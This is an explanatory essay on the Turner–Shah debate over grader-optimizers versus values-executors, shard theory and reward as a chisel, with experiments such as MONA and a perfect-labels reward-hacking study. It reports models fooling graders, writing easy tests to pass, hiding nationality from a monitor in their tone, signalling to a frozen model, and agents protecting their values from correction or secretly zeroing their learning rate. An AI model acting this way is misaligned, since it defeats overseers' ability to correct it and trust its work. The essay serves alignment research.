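If an agent judges by its current settings and takes into account that new settings would change its later behaviour, it avoids both the tiles and the user, and carries on collecting rocks. If it ignores this effect, it still leaves the tiles alone, but it lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds.

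Turner's reflective agent is supposed to foresee how changes to its values would affect its later behaviour. This is awkward for his case, because the foresight that leads the agent to protect a good diamond value would also lead it to protect a bad one from correction.

Judging by today's standard also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting existing errors. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a reward function gives some states too high a reward, an agent can exploit that without tampering with anything. A diamond-valuing agent would reject a plan to rewire its diamond shard to always output a huge number, because it would predict that the plan makes no diamonds. But it could still accept a plan that makes no diamonds if its world model mistakenly predicts that the plan will make them.

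### How often fooling plans come up

How often the agent makes that mistake depends heavily on which plans it considers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Turner's corrected loop runs for 1,000 rounds, so that the agent evaluates 5,000 suggestions. Suppose also that it accepts any fooling plan it sees. If the generative model produces one such plan per million suggestions, the chance that the agent sees at least one is

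1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5000, or about 0.5%.

If it produces one per thousand, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5000, or about 99.3%.

The loop and the diamond shard are the same in both cases, so the safety comes entirely from the generative model. This supports Turner's point that how an agent comes up with plans matters as much as how it scores them. It also supports Shah's view that calling one agent a values-executor and the other a grader-optimizer doesn't settle which is safe. A grader-optimizer whose generative model rarely suggested plans that fool its grader would have the same low risk, although Turner gives a reason to expect its training to make such plans common.

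Like a better grader, a better generative model protects the agent only until the agent considers many more plans. An AI that thinks for much longer therefore needs its generative model to improve, or needs to check the model's suggestions before evaluating them in detail.

In a related discussion, one commenter imagined an image generator trained on faces that produces 10,000 images, from which a face classifier picks the five with the highest scores. The commenter bet that all five would still be pictures of faces, because the generator rarely produces anything else. Conversely, Shah argued that Turner's agent would be more likely to find adversarial inputs if a designer replaced its generative model with a direct search for whatever raised the evaluator's output. Shah blamed the change in planning method, since the evaluator would be the same.

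### Shah's four safeguards

Shah listed four things that would make a system with a planner and an evaluator safer, and argued that both designs need all of them.

- The evaluator should know how the planner arrived at a plan. An evaluator that sees only an instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond may have no idea what it is for. A values-executor has an advantage here, because its world model and shards already contain the information that went into the plan. Shah replied that a good grader could see all of the reasoning behind a plan too, or even the AI's whole training history.
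- The planner should stay close to the kinds of plans that the evaluator has experience with.
- The evaluator should judge plans by its current beliefs, not by a prediction of what it will say later. Otherwise it might approve a plan to find a bug that makes its own output infinite.
- The AI's wisdom should keep up with its abilities. Shah thinks that some people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains, and that a values-executor might not be more careful. The evaluator should reject plans that make the planner far more powerful without also improving the evaluator.

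Shah would use a robust grader to oversee training and let the AI's motives turn out however they did, rather than set out to build a grader-optimizer. He thought it would probably be fine if the AI ended up seeking high scores from that grader, because a good grader would reject plans to look for its errors.

Turner credits the right kind of values with much of what the safeguards accomplish. But a diamond-valuing agent that understands the safeguards wants to keep them, because it expects to make fewer diamonds without them, while a grader-optimizer benefits from any way around them that its grader doesn't detect. Shah is therefore relying on a grader that the AI can't trick, which Turner doubts anyone will build.

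Turner put off a full reply until he and Shah had settled what the pseudocode was. He added that if Shah considered it a grader-optimizer, it was one Turner didn't think was obviously doomed.

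## Where the diamond value would come from

Turner compares an agent that has a flawed grader with an agent that already values diamonds. Rohin Shah accepted that an AI with good values would avoid the grader-optimizer's problem, but objected that the comparison skips the hard part, which is how the designer gives the AI those values. In the story of the two children, the mother simply gets value-child. Shah asked why she wouldn't get "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

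Turner replied that values needn't be perfect, since an agent that loses one rule from its diamond shard still wants diamonds. Shah meant a different kind of error. If a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards a plan that produced pictures, the agent may develop a shard that favours pictures. Or if the agent makes diamonds because it thinks "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and the trainer rewards it, then years later, when it is far more capable, it might fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah thinks a wrong shard is dangerous because, as Turner stresses, shards direct an agent's planning.

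Steven Byrnes pointed out that the programmer, the AI and the grader may each understand "diamonds" differently. A values-executor pursues diamonds as the AI understands them, and a grader-optimizer pursues them as the grader does. Either agent may find something that the programmer wouldn't count as a diamond, and the programmer would see that as an exploit. Byrnes argued that the values-executor seems free of conflict only because the description leaves out the programmer.

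Charles Foster defended Turner by separating how an agent thinks from how training makes it think that way. Training can go wrong under both designs, but a grader-optimizer will try to fool its grader even if training goes as planned. Foster also gave an example of a grader used only in training, in which an agent learns to do backflips from human ratings without learning to seek ratings and without anyone having to define a backflip.

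Shah agreed that two problems are usually worse than one, but he doubted that these two were separate. He argued that a trainer must be able to tell good plans from bad ones to avoid rewarding the wrong thoughts and instilling the wrong values, and that a trainer who can do this already has a robust grader. He called this argument loose and acknowledged that judging plans 80% well might be enough to instil a value, while a grader-optimizer might need more than 99%. Turner's case depends on that difference, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

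Foster thought the difficulty both approaches shared was understanding a model's reasons. If trainers could read those reasons, they could strengthen good motives without judging every plan. Shah was willing to count this as a way of judging plans. Foster would still use it to instil the right values directly, because a grader-optimizer would need constant restraint and have no motive to maintain it. Shah leaned towards a grader-optimizer, because people don't yet know what they want an AI to value. A grader can favour plans that help people decide between diamonds and sapphires, whereas someone training a values-executor has to choose which to reward.

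Turner later summarized how hard he thought he and Shah found each route:

| Task | Turner | Shah, according to Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent seek a grader's scores | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Make an agent hold a chosen value | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from the grader-optimizer, once it has the intended motive | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Get good results from the values-executor, once it has the intended motive | Hard | Hard |

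Turner filled in both columns and asked Shah whether they seemed reasonable, so the second column is only Turner's impression of Shah's view. Even in Turner's own column, neither step of the values route is easy.

### Rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds

Turner's ideas about training come from "Reward is not the optimization target", a 2022 essay whose central idea he developed with Quintin Pope. It argues against picturing reward as a prize that the trained agent wants. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, the change to the network after an action is

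Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the network's weights, α is the step size, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. The gradient gives the direction that makes the action more likely, and R determines how far the weights move. The agent doesn't need a concept of R. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting away trash, the update strengthens the computations that led it to do that.

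The formula doesn't rule out an agent that wants reward. If the robot put the trash away because it expected a reward, the update strengthens that reason too. Turner's claim that agents probably won't end up mainly seeking reward therefore depends on which reasons come first in training.

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* turns this idea into a training story. Turner presented it as a template that he expected to work for some reasonable design choices, not as a confident forecast. The aim is an AI that makes lots of diamonds, though not necessarily as many as possible. Human welfare isn't part of the goal, so the story still counts as a success if the AI kills everyone. It goes roughly like this:

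1. A network learns to predict large amounts of data of several kinds, and forms a concept of diamond along the way.
2. It learns to act by imitating people in a simulation, including people who move towards diamonds. It then transfers these skills to the real world.
3. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds, somewhere between 50 and 1,000 times. Its diamond concept is active when it earns these rewards, so the updates link that concept to its decisions. This creates a crude diamond shard.
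4. The agent trains on broader tasks, such as solving mazes, which make it more capable. It finishes each task near a diamond.
5. It becomes able to predict how further training would change it. Because it wants diamonds, it tries to keep that value.

In his reply, *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares argued that training which stays focused on diamonds produces a robot that steers towards them but never really learns to think. The broader tasks in step 4 are meant to fix this, but they make it less clear why the agent would keep caring about diamonds. Putting a diamond at the end of every maze helps, but the agent also finishes a maze before every reward, so it could come to value finishing mazes.

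Soares also expected the diamond shard to come with other shards, for glittering things, stones cut in stylized ways, or being close to diamonds "rather than" there being diamonds. The last is a natural worry when trainers reward closeness to diamonds, since an agent that only wants to be near diamonds might need just one. Turner asked why it would be "rather than" and not "in addition to". An agent that likes both glitter and diamonds could still make plenty of diamonds, but it may make mostly glass if glass satisfies most of what it wants and takes fewer resources to make. Turner agreed that the diamond shard could fail to form properly and called this a primary way the story could go wrong, but he thought relatively simple interventions would plausibly solve it.

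### How many rewards have to be right

One reader of the diamond story worried that if trainers sometimes reward the wrong thing, the agent may learn to predict what they reward instead of learning to value diamonds. Turner answered that a few mistakes would do little harm. For example, accidentally rewarding the agent as it turns away from a wall would slightly strengthen its habit of turning away from walls. The reader replied that mistakes can follow a simple pattern, which is easy to learn.

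Suppose trainers give 1,000 rewards and 30 of them are mistakes. If the mistakes are scattered among walls, chairs and doors, "approach diamonds" explains 970 rewards and no simple rule does much better. But if all 30 are for approaching cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation of diamond, "approach clear, sparkling stones" explains all 1,000. The error rate is 3% in both cases, but only the second gives the agent a consistent reason to learn the wrong value. It might still learn the right one, especially if its concept of diamond was already strong.

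Turner thought that critics of a reward scheme needed to say what the agent would learn from the scheme's mistakes and how that would change its behaviour, rather than compare the scheme with a perfect one. The zirconia example does this for one kind of mistake.

Another commenter distinguished two kinds of unfamiliar situation. Some would practically never come up unless someone searched for them, such as a sequence of lights and clicks that brainwashes a person into wanting to kick puppies. Others are missing from the training data but arise naturally, such as a series of videos that teaches knitting. The commenter argued that rewards need to be right in natural situations, including those where the AI has hidden a diamond from the system that checks for diamonds.

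Turner doubted even this, but argued that if it were true, trainers would only have to reward carefully in situations that actually occur, until the AI was smart enough to steer its own training. Judging 1,000 real events is far easier than the robust grading that a grader-optimizer would need.

This is Turner's best answer to Shah, because it explains how someone's judgment could be good enough to instil a value but not good enough to serve as an AI's goal. Its weakness is that the agent's behaviour helps determine which situations occur. If the agent stumbles on a trick that fools its trainers, they reward the agent, and it uses the trick more often. A few real mistakes can then produce a strong habit, even though nobody searched through billions of plans.

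### Reward as a chisel

In "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems" (December 2022), Turner builds on these arguments to reject a common plan for alignment. The plan relies on a loss function, which scores a network's errors during training. Designers write a loss function that captures what they want, use it to train an AI, and get the AI to care only about that function. Turner had already argued that an agent doesn't need a robust grader, and here he adds that the loss function doesn't need to express the designers' goal either.

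Turner compared reward to a chisel, which can carve a statue without looking like one. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for just lifting its front paws. That isn't the trainer's goal, but the treat moves the dog towards standing.

Turner also gave the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. Past rewards helped build the soldier's love of his friends and country, and he acts out of that love, not to trigger his brain's reward system. Turner inferred that human values arise from what the common plan would call a failure, because people care about more than the signal that trained them. This is good evidence that reward can create values other than a desire for reward, but weaker evidence that a designer can choose those values, since people's upbringings also produce greed and cruelty.

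Turner thinks trainers should be most careful in the early and middle parts of training, because a superintelligent AI that didn't want to change could secretly set its own learning rate to zero. Early training is also when people can most easily supervise the AI and study what is happening inside it.

Shah agreed that the chisel picture is more accurate than the usual shorthand, in which training finds whatever does well on the loss. He compared the shorthand to Newtonian mechanics and Turner's picture to quantum mechanics, which is closer to the truth but harder to reason with.

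One reviewer called the post the most important on shard theory because it explained what the theory implied for alignment research. Another agreed with Turner about graders and loss functions but drew the opposite conclusion, that if the loss function doesn't determine an AI's values, designers have even less control than they thought. Turner described the main unsolved problem as learning to predict which inner motives a given set of rewards will produce. In a discussion of the diamond story, another commenter asked how anyone could find out whether values form reliably before relying on it.

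### Experiments with trained models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of training with an overseer who can't spot every trick. Shah was the senior author. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA instead uses r₀ + A₀, where A₀ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

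In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but did better on those tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

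In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced its score. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

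Farquhar and colleagues also once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid nationality in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, which affected what it tried during training. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens what a model already does, so the same reward can have different effects on different models.

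MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. It also failed when the overseer's approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model make the final decision and based approval on how well that model did. The cheating returned when the trained model learned to signal nationality to the frozen one.

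These results support part of each side's case. An imperfect overseer prevented some serious cheating, which makes it harder to dismiss every approval-based method. But the improvement came from changing which behaviour the rewards could strengthen, as Turner would expect, rather than from a grader that judged every plan correctly. According to the paper, a MONA agent also still has an incentive to manipulate the person who approves its current step.

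Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether correct rewards are enough. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, so the model could pass every test only by writing special code for the incorrect one. A prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples without the prompt that encouraged cheating.

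The model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind, and almost as much as a model trained only on cheating solutions with the prompt left in. Cheating fell when the researchers kept the prompt in and trained on honest solutions.

The reasoning that came before the solutions probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding code to work around the mistake, then wrote a correct solution. Training on this example taught it to write honest code, but also to think about cheating.

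The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. In every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. Some commenters thought he was claiming too much credit, since researchers had long discussed models that do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Another pointed out that strengthening a written line of reasoning differs from strengthening the hidden computation that produced it. An update may make the model produce the same words in an easier way. The experiment also used supervised training on selected answers rather than reinforcement learning, and it covered only one kind of coding task. The researchers said this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models cheated.

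The result also makes Turner's diamond story harder to rely on. Even if trainers reward the robot only when it reaches real diamonds, it may be thinking about pleasing them as it does so, so they would need to know something about its reasons as well as its actions.

The more recent *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows how much the quality of rewards can matter. In it, a model learned to explain decisions by citing the features that mattered. With an exact reward for good explanations, its average score on new cases rose from 0.731 to 0.871 in two runs. With a flawed checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision, the model learned to cheat by adding unnecessary features, which the checker couldn't detect as unnecessary. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered.

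*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why trainers may not notice when they reward wrong answers. Without other information about which answers are correct, nobody can tell from even a complete training record, including the model's answers, the checker's verdicts and the model's weights, which rewarded answers were wrong. Trainers who want to know whether their 1,000 diamond rewards went to real diamonds therefore need another way to check the stones.

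### Does the model want the task or the score?

A model can cheat without wanting a high score, so cheating doesn't prove that it is a grader-optimizer. In the perfect-labels experiment, training never rewarded a cheating solution, yet the model cheated more afterwards. Learning to think about the tests may have been enough to cause this. Honest work is equally ambiguous evidence of what a model wants, because evaluation-child also worked honestly while that earned the best ratings.

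Foster used the video game CoinRun to explain the problem. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, an agent that pursues the coin behaves like one that just goes right. Moving the coin shows which behavior the agent has learned. The equivalent for a coding model would be to tell it that the tests no longer affect its score. If it believes this and stops writing easy tests, it was probably responding to the score. If it keeps writing them, it may have formed a habit.

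The two explanations can be hard to separate even in theory. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes a model that exploits its checker as maximizing reward, as its trainers taught it to. Turner objects to this use of "maximizing". Evolution favoured people who had many children, but most people don't try to have as many as possible. Likewise, a model that training selected for high reward might not take control of the reward button and press it forever. Doing so would be strong evidence that the model is a grader-optimizer, but leaving the button alone wouldn't show that it values its task, because it might have learned a habit that never involved the button.
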